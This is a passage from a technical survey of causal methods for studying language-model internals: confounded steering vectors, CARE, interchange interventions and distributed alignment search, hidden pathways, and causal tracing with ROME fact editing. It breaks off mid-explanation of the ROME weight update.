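With only two classes, the projection can fail completely. In the earlier example of formal and legal texts, the formal and informal texts have the same scatter matrix, so A is zero at r = 1 and gives no basis for choosing a direction. If the method keeps one direction, a smaller r selects (1, 1), which contains even more topic than the original vector (1, 0.8). A larger r selects (1, −1), which makes a text more formal but moves it away from law by the same amount. The AxBench results fit this dependence on other concepts. Adding five to ten other concepts clearly improved steering compared with using only the neutral texts, and adding 20 worked slightly better, but the score declined with 50.

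Projection also helped without a planted topic, raising the AxBench score of ordinary difference-of-means vectors by 0.28 to 0.36 points in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Ordinary vectors thus contain a good deal that doesn't help express the concept, but this result doesn't identify what. Xenos and colleagues name style and length as likely confounders, but they planted only topic.

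### When the vector changes the answer label

When a steering vector also carries an answer label, the label is harder to spot than a topic, which makes steered text look odd enough that a reader may notice, because the label can make the model look better at its task. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a task in which a model decides whether one statement entails or contradicts another. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", whereas "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got nearly all the entailments right and all 4,957 contradictions wrong.

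To fix this, the researchers took the model's average activation on 100 contradictions that it got right after seeing worked examples and subtracted its average on 100 that it got wrong. The model answered "contradiction" in every success and "entailment" in every failure, so the difference of means can't separate better reasoning from a different label. Adding the resulting vector at layer 13 of 16 whenever the correct answer was "contradiction" raised accuracy on those items to 100%.

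Yuan and Vlachos then added the same vector while the model judged 500 entailments, which it already handled well. Better reasoning should have left these answers unchanged, but accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the number of entailments that the model labelled as contradictions rose from 2 to 298. The timing of the edit also suggests that the vector acts on the label rather than the reasoning. Adding the vector only where the model writes its answer produced the full improvement on contradictions, while adding it only during the preceding reasoning produced none. On three other reasoning tests, adding a constant to the label's output score gave exactly the same accuracy as steering.

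This is good behavioural evidence that the vector mostly encodes the label, but the researchers didn't measure the angle between the vector and the model's output directions for the two labels. They also write that no strength fixes contradictions without harming entailments, yet they report 100% accuracy on the original task for strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, with a collapse at 1.5. If that figure covers both contradictions and entailments, the model could already distinguish them and only needed a lower threshold for answering "contradiction". Shifting the threshold would then be a real improvement, though not in reasoning.

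Yuan and Vlachos propose three remedies but report no results for them. The first is to balance the labels within the successes and within the failures. This would require many entailments that the model wrongly calls contradictions, and it made only two such errors in 500, so positivity almost fails. The second is to remove the part of the vector that lies along the output directions for the labels. This needs no new data, but layer 13 may also encode the label along other directions, which the last three layers could still turn into an answer. The third is to swap labels in the templates, so that label and logical structure vary separately. This addresses the correlation in the templates, where it arises, if the model's answers change with the labels.

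### Learning one direction across several contexts

A correlation can also differ from one set of texts to another, and a vector that relies on it will then fail on new texts. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies of unreliable steering vectors. Daniel Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that a direction learned in one context can fail in another. In 2025, Joschka Braun and colleagues linked such failures to concepts that have no single coherent representation. Confounding can cause a direction to fail in a new context, but the lack of a coherent representation can cause failures even in perfectly balanced data, because the model may encode a concept differently in different contexts.

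Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), the method that Karlekar and colleagues propose, tries to handle both. It calls each context an environment, such as a prompt style or a type of sentence, and needs a label for the environment of every training example. It learns one shared direction w₀ and, for each environment z, a residual direction w_z at right angles to w₀. Both have length 1. The two directions together predict whether the concept is present:

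c = w₀·h + w_z·h + b

P(concept | h, z) = σ(c)

CARE minimises

loss = λ₁ · mean_z ℓ(c, y) + λ₂ · mean_z ℓ(w_z·h, y) + λ₃ · Ω

Here y is the true label, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, and mean_z averages over examples within each environment and then over environments. The first term trains both directions together. The second trains each residual to predict the concept by itself, which keeps the residual informative. The optional term Ω penalises a shared direction that works better in some environments than in others. It can be the variance of the shared direction's loss across environments, the gap between the worst environment's loss and the average, or a measure of how much each environment's loss would change if the predictions were scaled up or down. The researchers choose Ω and the three weights using held-out data from the training distribution.

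After training, a user can apply w₀ alone, or add the residual if the environment is known.

The main test is whether a direction still works when a correlation from training disappears. In one task, the concept was the grammatical number of a subject, and the environment was the structure of the phrase, which was either simple ("The grandfather") or contained a relative clause ("The grandfather that the father visits"). In training, 95% of singular subjects were in simple phrases and 95% of plural subjects were in phrases with relative clauses. The test data kept this correlation, removed it or reversed it. The table gives the accuracy (%) with which each direction identified number in Gemma-2B, a small Google model.

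| Direction | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 93.3 | 50.0 | 6.0 |
| Logistic regression | 92.5 | 51.2 | 9.2 |
| CARE, shared direction | 94.3 | 82.0 | 68.5 |
| CARE, shared plus residual | 93.3 | 54.3 | 12.8 |

A classifier that relied only on relative clauses, not number, would score about 95%, 50% and 5%. The difference in means scores very close to this. Its three scores are exactly the same in GPT-2 and Mistral's Ministral-3B as in Gemma-2B, as one would expect if it were detecting sentence structure in all three models. Three existing methods that use environment labels to learn one stable direction did no better, scoring 9% to 11% on the reversed data in Gemma-2B.

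Adding the residual removes most of CARE's advantage here, probably because nearly all the training examples with a relative clause are plural. The residual for that environment can therefore lower its loss by always pushing the prediction towards plural. Back-door adjustment avoids this by comparing singular with plural within each environment, whereas CARE's loss does not balance the labels in this way.

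The shared direction's advantage is real, but the environment labels may not explain it. Karlekar and colleagues tested CARE's sensitivity to errors by flipping some of these labels at random. With half flipped, the labels contained no information about sentence structure, yet the shared direction in Ministral-3B still scored 75.0% on the reversed data, compared with 77.6% with correct labels. In GPT-2, accuracy rose from 83.5% to 88.0%. The researchers describe this as stability. It also suggests that some other part of the training makes the direction robust, perhaps the rule that fixes its length.

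Their synthetic tests support the same conclusion. They planted concepts in real GPT-2 activations, trained on data with a strong correlation and tested on data where that correlation was reversed. When the environment added only a spurious shift, ordinary logistic regression scored 99.7%, and no version of CARE did better. When the two environments encoded the concept in conflicting directions, logistic regression scored 54%, while the versions of CARE that also used the residuals scored 92% to 96%.

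They also prove that CARE recovers the true shared direction under certain conditions, which include that both labels are equally common in every environment and that the environment has no separate effect on the activations. These assumptions rule out confounding. The theory and the synthetic tests therefore support CARE mainly as a way to handle different encodings, and the case that it corrects for confounding depends on the tests with real tasks.

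Those tests covered 30 settings: ten combinations of task, model and layer, each with three kinds of test data. The tasks were grammatical number, harmful requests and toxic statements. In 28 settings, at least one of CARE's two versions was significantly more accurate than every competitor. This count uses the better version in each setting, but a user would have to choose one in advance. The shared direction can also do worse than guessing. It scored 44.5% on the reversed data for harmful requests at layer 10 of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

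### Why a poor detector can still steer well

Karlekar and colleagues also measured how the directions affect behaviour. They edited the activations to reverse the concept, then computed the ratio of the original continuation's probability to that of its opposite, such as "is" and "are". They report the geometric mean of this ratio over the examples. Lower is better, and a value below 1 means that the edit made the opposite continuation more likely than the original. For grammatical number in Gemma-2B, the ratio was between 1.34 and 2.71 for CARE's shared direction and between 2.06 and 10.3 for the difference in means, so neither edit made the opposite verb more likely than the original on average.

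Over all 30 settings, CARE had the lowest ratio in 19 and the difference in means in 11. Ten of those 11 are on GPT-2, a 2019 model, and the other is on refusal in Gemma-2B. The settings also overlap, since the 11 wins come from only five combinations of task, model and layer. Some effects are still very large. At layer 11 of GPT-2, the difference in means classified toxic statements with 54% accuracy when all target groups were equally common, barely better than guessing. Yet steering along it raised the share of toxic continuations from 17.5% to 94.6%, while CARE's shared direction plus residual raised it to 52.2%.

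A vector can be poor at detecting a concept and still be able to change it. Suppose that in the formality example the topic signal is twice as large, so the activation is (C, 2Z). The difference in means is then (1, 1.6). To classify a text, we multiply its activation by this vector and compare the result with the midpoint between the two class averages, which is 2.1. A formal text that is not about law scores 1.0 and an informal legal text scores 3.2, so the classifier gets both wrong. It is right about 90% of texts in the original data, 50% if topic and formality are uncorrelated, and 10% if the correlation reverses. The topic component causes these errors, but adding the vector still raises C by a full unit, as the clean vector (1, 0) would.

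The behavioural test also does not identify which part of the vector produces the expected continuation. If the topic component raises the probability of that continuation, the ratio improves just as it would if the concept had raised it. A low ratio can therefore come from either a clean vector or a badly confounded one. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to score a control concept, for example by checking whether steering towards a plural verb also makes the model write as if the phrase contained a relative clause.

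A third possible reason is that later layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others. In the toxicity and refusal tests, the researchers added all directions at one fixed strength for each task and model, so a direction the model is more sensitive to would have a larger effect. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) found that differences in means had 26% more influence on the output than linear probe directions of the same length. They didn't test GPT-2 or CARE, so this explanation is only a plausible one for the 11 settings.

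### Directions that later layers barely respond to

Weak influence on later layers is a separate problem from confounding, in which a vector can strongly change the output because of something other than the intended concept. A vector with weak influence may contain the right concept and still barely change the output, which could lead a researcher to conclude that the model does not use the concept.

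Shafran and Geva split the effect of a small edit into three factors. They measure a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it, marked by a vector r that is 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others. If v is the steering vector and J is the matrix that converts small changes in the activation into changes in the output scores, then

change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

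The standard deviations σ and the correlation both weight each token by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the edit changes the output. The second, responsiveness, is small when the concept's tokens are either very unlikely or almost certain in the current context. The third, alignment, measures whether the change favours the concept's tokens over others.

Researchers estimated capacity, responsiveness and alignment for 50 concepts in four models and sorted the cases by whether each factor was high or low. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, steering could suppress the concept it was meant to promote. Alignment also varied with the text. The direction that best promoted a concept in one context kept at most about 40% of its alignment in another.

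Capacity was concentrated in about 1% of the available dimensions, so Shafran and Geva trained "causal probes", linear probes restricted to the 128 directions with the most capacity. They generated steered text with these probes and with ordinary ones, and a language model scored the text for concept and fluency.

| Model | Effective number of high-capacity directions (median) | Median steering gain |
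|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.8 | 118% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.3 | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1 | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 17% |

Median accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what an ordinary probe learns therefore helps it recognise the concept but has little effect on what the model writes. The gains were larger in the two models with the most concentrated capacity, although four models are too few to establish a pattern.

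Selecting for capacity doesn't remove confounding and can make it worse. In the original two-number example, the score for "plaintiff" depends only on topic, so the topic axis has all the capacity and the formality axis has none. A formality probe restricted to high-capacity directions would have to use (0, 1), which is pure topic. It would still identify formal texts with 90% accuracy, and it would steer the output strongly. This probe would therefore produce a large gain in steering with a small loss in detection. Shafran and Geva partly guard against this confounding by having a judge look for the concept itself in the steered text, but they don't score correlated concepts.

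### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A steering vector can also work as intended in a short prompt and do the opposite later in the same conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Google DeepMind, January 2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied this in Gemma 3, mainly the 27-billion-parameter version. They trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones, then told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers. The probe's readings flipped, so false answers now looked true.

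One explanation is confounding. In ordinary prompts, the true answer is also the answer the model should give, so a probe can learn either property. Lampinen and colleagues balanced this confounder by adding opposite-day examples, in which the model should give the false answer, to the training data. The new probe still flipped in long conversations, but mainly for questions related to the conversation. After the model processed a script in which it praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god, the probe classified false answers about chakras as true, while its results for general science questions stayed roughly the same.

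The steering test used a different direction, which predicts from the token before the answer whether the model will say "yes" or "no". In an empty context, steering along this direction pushed the model towards "yes", as intended. After the chakra conversation, the same edit pushed the model towards "no" on questions about chakras. After a conversation about whether the model was conscious, the effect on questions about consciousness did not reverse. A vector that works in one long conversation may therefore not work in another.

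The cause of the reversal is not known. The model may encode the answer differently once it is playing a role, as CARE assumes can happen between environments. This fits another probe result, in which the readings switched back and forth as the model took alternate sides of a scripted argument. Or the direction may have contained something else that matched the answer in short prompts and stopped matching it later. The opposite-day examples would balance only the confounders that the opposite-day prompt separates. In both cases, the earlier conversation is an effect modifier, so effects of opposite sign could cancel in an average over short and long contexts. Lampinen and colleagues steered in only two conversations, so it is unclear how often such reversals happen.

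## Do counterfactual pairs remove the confounding?

The steering vectors in the previous section went wrong because their example texts differed in more than the concept. Counterfactual pairs, such as "The boy with the keys" and "The boys with the keys", differ only in the concept. Researchers can use these pairs to measure a concept's true effect and to construct the edit itself.

In an interchange intervention, a researcher first writes down a causal model of how the network might solve a task. They then run the network on a base input, replacing part of its activation with the corresponding part from a source input. They make the same swap in the causal model and check whether the two outputs agree. Ordinary activation patching doesn't need a causal model that predicts the result.

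Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task that makes the prediction easy to follow. The network receives four items and should answer "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One possible causal model computes whether the first two items match (L), then whether the last two match (R), and then compares L with R.

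| Run | Items | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A A B C | same | different | no |
| Source | D E F F | different | same | no |
| Base, with L from the source | – | different | different | yes |

Both inputs give "no" by themselves, so a swap that produces "yes" can't have copied the source's answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

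### What pairing holds fixed

In the example of formal and legal texts, the score for "plaintiff" depends only on topic. If a researcher replaces the activation of a random informal text with that of a random formal text, the score rises by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, the same confounded figure as before. If the researcher instead uses the activation of a formal version of the same text, the topic stays the same and the score correctly doesn't change.

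Pairing is the extreme case of back-door adjustment, since it compares each text only with its own counterfactual version. The researcher doesn't have to label the confounders or even know what they are. For example, few datasets record an author's opinion of a politician, but that opinion cancels out of the comparison, along with everything else the two texts share.

Real pairs are rarely this clean. Let ε be the average change in topic when a pair changes from informal to formal. With the additive activations from earlier, the average difference within pairs is

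v = u + εw

and the error in the estimated effect is εβ_Z. If the people who write the formal versions turn one text in ten into a legal text, ε is 0.1 and the error is 0.1 instead of 0.8. Slips in opposite directions cancel in this average, although they still spoil the estimates for single texts. Slips in the same direction don't cancel, and collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help. The restaurant reviews in which an edit to the ambiance also turned "hated" into "loved" show how easily a writer can change too much.

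For concepts that can't vary alone at all, ε is 1, as in the earlier example where every change of sentiment came with a change of topic. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetic and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

Even a perfect pair of texts doesn't isolate the concept inside the network. If the network predicts a text's topic from its formality, swapping the whole activation transfers that prediction too. The researcher still has to find the part of the activation that represents the concept.

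### Learning which part to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, finds this part by training. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it as a gradient-based search over linear subspaces. A subspace is a set of directions, and the swap replaces only the part of the activation that lies along them:

h′ = h_base + QᵀQ(h_source − h_base)

The rows of Q are k perpendicular directions of length 1, and the researcher chooses k in advance. Training adjusts Q, but not the network's weights, so that the network's output after each swap matches the causal model's prediction as closely as possible. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on new inputs.

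For the matching task, Geiger and colleagues couldn't find groups of neurons that corresponded to L and R. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) recounts that rotating the activations was enough to reveal both variables. The network had spread each one linearly over many neurons.

A subspace can pass this test and still carry information about other attributes. If a researcher replaces the whole activation for "Paris" with the one for "Tokyo", the model should output that Paris is in Japan, but it will probably also output that people there speak Japanese. RAVEL, a benchmark that Jing Huang and colleagues published in 2024, therefore gives each method two scores. The cause score is the share of swaps after which the target attribute takes the source's value. The isolation score is the share of tests in which another attribute keeps the base's value, and the overall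 score is the average of the two. Swapping the whole activation would get a perfect cause score and a very low isolation score, and an edit that does nothing would get the reverse.

City attributes also show the difficulty with concepts that can't vary alone. Changing only Paris's country to Japan would leave the city in Europe. No real city is in both Japan and Europe, so ordinary text can't show what the network's activation for that combination should be.

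### Scoring edits made without pairs

Probe-based edits don't need counterfactual pairs. Canby and colleagues developed scores for these edits that resemble RAVEL's. They compare a probe's predicted probabilities with a target using total variation distance (TV), which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

completeness of a counterfactual edit = 1 − TV(prediction after the edit, certainty in the new value)

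completeness of a removal = 1 − k/(k − 1) × TV(prediction after the edit, equal probabilities)

selectivity = 1 − TV(control prediction after the edit, control prediction before it) / m

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Here k is the number of values the concept can take, and m is the largest possible distance, so every score runs from 0 to 1. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the other two scores, so it is low if either of them is low. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its reliability is 0 if its completeness is 0.

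The predictions come from validation probes, which Canby and colleagues trained separately from the probes that guide the edits, on different sentences. They selected the validation probes' sentences so that the subject's grammatical number was independent of the number of the noun just before the verb. Otherwise, the validation probe for one noun might have relied on the other noun's number. They left the natural correlation between the two nouns' numbers in the editing probes' training data, because researchers who use these methods often can't remove it.

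They compared six methods on BERT by editing the activation at the masked verb in Wikipedia sentences. INLP and RLACE remove the subject's number from the activation. RLACE chooses the directions to delete by training a projection to stop a classifier from recovering the concept. AlterRep reuses INLP's classifiers but moves the activation to the opposite side of their boundaries. The three gradient-based methods, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, make limited changes to the activation so that a small neural network predicts the opposite number. The table shows the results for each method in the last layer, at its most reliable setting.

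| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Counterfactual, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removal, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

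The gradient-based methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The two removal methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues conclude that removal is far less reliable than counterfactual intervention and may not be an effective way to study what a model uses.

The comparison between INLP and AlterRep is the most informative because both use the same classifiers, so the large gap between them must come from what they do with the directions. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal is itself flawed. English has sentences with plural subjects, such as "boys", but none with a subject that lacks number, so the validation probes were never trained on an activation of that kind. If this is right, the low completeness may be partly due to the probes.

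It is also harder for a removal to score well. If a validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.88 after an edit, the edit's completeness is 0.88 when scored as a change to plural but only 0.24 when scored as a removal. A counterfactual edit can keep pushing the activation until the probe is certain, whereas a removal has to bring the probability to exactly 0.5. This difference probably explains part of the gap, although Canby and colleagues regard their framework as equally fair to both.

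AlterRep also had the clearest effect on behaviour. BERT originally preferred the correct verb form in 98.6% of sentences, and AlterRep reduced this to almost zero in most settings. General damage would tend to push accuracy towards 50%, so the nearly complete reversal suggests that the edit switched the grammatical number.

These results cover one model from 2018, one task and two properties with two values each. The two properties, the grammatical numbers of two nouns, have a correlation of only about 0.17, calculated from the counts that Canby and colleagues give for their test sentences. That is well below the 0.5 at which Mueller and colleagues saw probes get worse, so the study provides little evidence about strongly correlated concepts such as gender and profession. Even with this weak correlation, AlterRep's selectivity was only 0.72.

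### Making the concept independent by calculation

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, try to remove the correlation without collecting pairs. They split each activation into h∥, the part that lies in the concept's subspace, and h⊥, the remainder. The preceding text determines both parts, and this common cause can make h⊥ predict the concept even if h⊥ doesn't encode it.

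In their example, "walk" occurs only in the plural (30% of cases) and "go" only in the singular (70%), so the verb completely determines grammatical number. An eraser that removed all information about number would also have to remove the verb's identity. Perfect linear erasure of formality damaged information about topic in the same way.

Guerner and colleagues instead measure information under an artificial distribution in which the two parts are independent:

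q(h∥, h⊥) = p(h∥) p(h⊥)

This amounts to combining the remainder of each activation with concept parts from other texts chosen at random. "Walk" is then just as likely to come with the singular part as "go" is, so the verb's identity no longer predicts the number. A correct subspace gets a good score without deleting the verb.

The same recombination gives them a counterfactual edit:

p(word | h⊥, do(C = c)) = Σ_g p(word | h⊥ + g∥) p(g | c)

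To make the next verb plural, Guerner and colleagues keep h⊥, the remainder of the current activation, and add g∥, the concept part of an activation g from a plural context. They then average the predictions over many such contexts. This resembles an interchange intervention with many unpaired sources. Keeping h⊥ serves the same purpose as pairing, but only if the concept subspace is right. If h∥ also contains topic information, each g∥ adds the topic of its own source context. They found the subspace with LEACE, which relies on correlations, because optimising their own measure would have taken too much computation.

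Several ratios measure how well the concept part is separated from the remainder, and each is ideally 1. Erasure measures how much of the information about the concept is gone from the remainder, and encapsulation measures how much of it the concept part holds by itself. Containment is high if the concept part holds little other information, and stability is high if the remainder keeps that other information.

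| Concept | Model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, English | GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Verb number, English | Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Grammatical gender, French | French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

For number, a single direction holds about half of the information, and deleting it does almost no damage to the rest. Setting the number along that direction made both English models prefer the matching verb form almost as often as the unedited models had preferred the correct one. The intervention failed for French gender, where accuracy was lower than after erasure. Guerner and colleagues attribute the failure to the French model, which is smaller and had less training data, and they also saw worse results for number in smaller English models. But they didn't test a larger French model, so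 another possible explanation is that gender needs more than one direction.

The edit also improved some estimates on CEBaB, the benchmark of restaurant reviews. For BERT's five-star ratings, it reduced LEACE's error in direction from 0.77 to 0.58 and its overall error from 0.80 to 0.75, close to the 0.74 for a plain regression on the four aspects. For GPT-2, the error in direction stayed at about 1, no better than a random guess. Some of the improvement for BERT probably comes from setting a value instead of deleting it, since many of CEBaB's questions are about changes from one value to another.

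### Can a swap work through the wrong pathway?

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that swapping a subspace can produce the right output through a pathway that is normally dormant. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for any part of a network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under an intervention.

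A three-number activation (p, q, r) shows how this can happen. Here p equals the concept C, q equals 2C but isn't used by any later layer, and r is 0 in every ordinary run. The output is p + r. A base with C = 0 has activation (0, 0, 0), and a source with C = 1 has activation (1, 2, 0). Replacing the base's component along the direction (0, 1, 1) with the source's gives (0, 1, 1), and the output becomes 1, as the causal model predicts. But the swap left p unchanged, and p is the only number through which the concept affects the output in ordinary runs. The swap changed the activation only because q differs between the base and the source, and it changed the output only through r.

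The two inputs in this example are a perfect pair, so better texts wouldn't help. DAS could easily choose this direction, because it selects directions only by whether they produce the predicted output.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations most researchers would accept can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov's team had trained and tested its subspaces. The dispute is therefore mostly about how often real networks contain such pathways and how often DAS uses them.

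In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied both questions in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. They first planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt unless an edit pushed the later layers outside their normal range. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which successful swaps had depended on them.

DAS used the planted pathways heavily. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". In three of the four pathway designs, the planted pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on this task. For subject–verb agreement, the share of such successes ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen. High interchange accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the normal mechanism if an easier pathway exists.

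One safeguard is to check whether the edited activation is close to those from ordinary runs. On the pronoun task, this check did worse than chance, because swaps that worked through a planted pathway were closer to ordinary activations than genuine swaps were. Liu and Chen had more success when they forced later neurons back into the range they have in ordinary runs with the same output and measured how much of the decision disappeared.

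In unmodified models, the results of this test support Wu and colleagues. At most 0.8% of the successes from standard methods, including DAS, lost more than a typical decision margin. Liu and Chen then barred DAS from using its original direction and the main direction along which the activations vary. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes failed the test. The concept probably extends beyond the excluded directions. In Qwen, however, 49 of 154 successes on agreement relied on unusual activity. Liu and Chen call these 49 candidates because they can't confirm the mechanism without a planted pathway to switch off.

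The test detected 80% to 94% of the successes that depended on planted pathways in the three designs with visibly unusual neurons. It detected at most 2.6% in the fourth design, where each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. Hidden pathways with visibly unusual neurons therefore seem rare in these models and tasks, but subtler ones could be common.

Penalising unusual activity in later layers during DAS training may also help. On GPT-2's pronoun task, this reduced the share of successes that relied on visible planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Liu and Chen haven't tested the penalty on larger models.

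### Can any network match any causal model?

DAS searches only for linear subspaces, but the definition of a causal match doesn't require linearity. Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers allow any invertible map from activations to the variables of a causal model, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under fairly weak conditions. Each layer has to keep enough information to identify the input, each possible output has to be produced by some activation in every layer, and the network has to be large enough to fit the algorithm.

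If an activation identifies the input, an unrestricted map can look up the value of the algorithm's variable for that input and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map can convert the new combination of coordinates into an activation that produces the required output. A perfect match may therefore result from the map's computation and not reflect how the network solves the task.

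Sutter and colleagues replaced DAS's rotation with a reversible neural network. On the matching task, this reached over 80% interchange accuracy in small networks with random weights. They also used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". On a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a nonlinear map reached near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training, including before training began, although the model only started to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps followed the model's ability more closely but sometimes scored higher than the model.

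The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the map. For an algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step, even the nonlinear maps stayed near 50% accuracy. Accuracy was also low when the test sentences about giving used names that were not in the training data.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem but distinguishes matching a network to an algorithm from using that algorithm to explain behaviour. The network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives a researcher full control over it. But a good explanation should also predict behaviour on new inputs. A child who solves the matching task with shapes and faces by computing L and R should also be able to solve it with arrows. By this standard, the maps that failed on new names explain little. Sutter and colleagues similarly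 conclude from that failure that generalisation should play a crucial role.

New inputs are a useful test for confounding only if they break the correlation. A map that conflates formality with topic would still pass a test on thousands of new texts if 90% of the formal ones were again about law.

The other obvious answer is to restrict the search to linear maps, but the evidence for it is mixed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. But Canby and colleagues found that nonlinear edits were more reliable than linear ones in most of BERT's layers, which suggests that a linear search could miss part of a concept there.

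In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) assume that each concept has its own block of coordinates. They find that a change of coordinates preserves every causal model built on those blocks if and only if it is an invertible change within blocks followed by a reordering of the coordinates. An invertible nonlinear map that stays within blocks therefore preserves all of these models, while a rotation that mixes two blocks may break some of them.

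In their example, two coordinates each hold one binary concept, and the change of coordinates replaces the first with a value that indicates whether the two differ. To set the first concept to 0 in the new coordinates, a researcher has to copy the second coordinate into the first, so the edit depends on the concept it should leave alone. This makes precise what an alignment map must not do, but the proof assumes blocks that already match the concepts, so it doesn't show which of the many maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem found the right blocks.

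## Can a single fact be located in a model and removed?

Researchers can write counterfactual pairs for grammatical number, but a single fact is harder to isolate. "Paris is the capital of France" joins a subject (Paris), a relation (being the capital of) and an object (France), and the fact is the link between them. To vary only that link, a researcher would need texts from a world in which Paris is the capital of Italy and everything else about Paris, Italy and France is the same. No dataset contains such texts, so the link has only one value in the data and positivity fails. Replacing "Paris" with "Marseille" would change every other fact about the subject too, and replacing the relation would change the question.

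Facts also imply other facts, so the researcher has to decide whether the people of this Paris would still speak French.

A fact encoding is whatever in a model's weights or activations makes it output a particular combination of subject, relation and object. In 2022, Elazar and colleagues used facts as their example of something concept interventions can't target, because nobody can easily erase the encoding of one subject–object pair from a trained model. That same year, another team published a method that appeared to locate and rewrite single facts.

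### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, called their search method causal tracing. It is a form of activation patching that starts from a damaged prompt. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle", it takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every activation.
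2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer.

The indirect effect of that activation is the probability it recovers:

indirect effect = P("Seattle" | noise, activation restored) − P("Seattle" | noise)

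Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 activation at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring perceptron outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. Activations at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the last layers, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

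Meng and colleagues also restored an activation while holding the perceptrons' outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoration then lost its effect in the lowest layers but kept most of it in higher layers. They concluded that perceptrons in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

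The trace is good evidence that this token matters, but the patch carries more than one fact. The noise destroys everything the model could use about the Space Needle, and the clean activation restores all of it, including that it is a tower and that it is American. A large effect therefore shows that the activation contains enough about the subject to produce "Seattle", but not that the link to Seattle is stored at that layer. One test would be to trace several relations for the same subject, such as the tower's city, height and architect. If the effect peaked at the same layer for all of them, the trace would probably be locating the subject rather than any one fact.

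### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues then tried to change facts where the trace peaked, using a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). A perceptron has two weight matrices. The first produces a pattern of neuron activity, which they call a key, k. The second, W, turns the key into an output, the value v = Wk. ROME treats W as a lookup table and changes one entry.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers first compute the subject's key k\*, averaging over 50 short random texts that each end in "The Space Needle". They then search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the perceptron's output. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", to protect the subject's other properties. Finally, they change the matrix:

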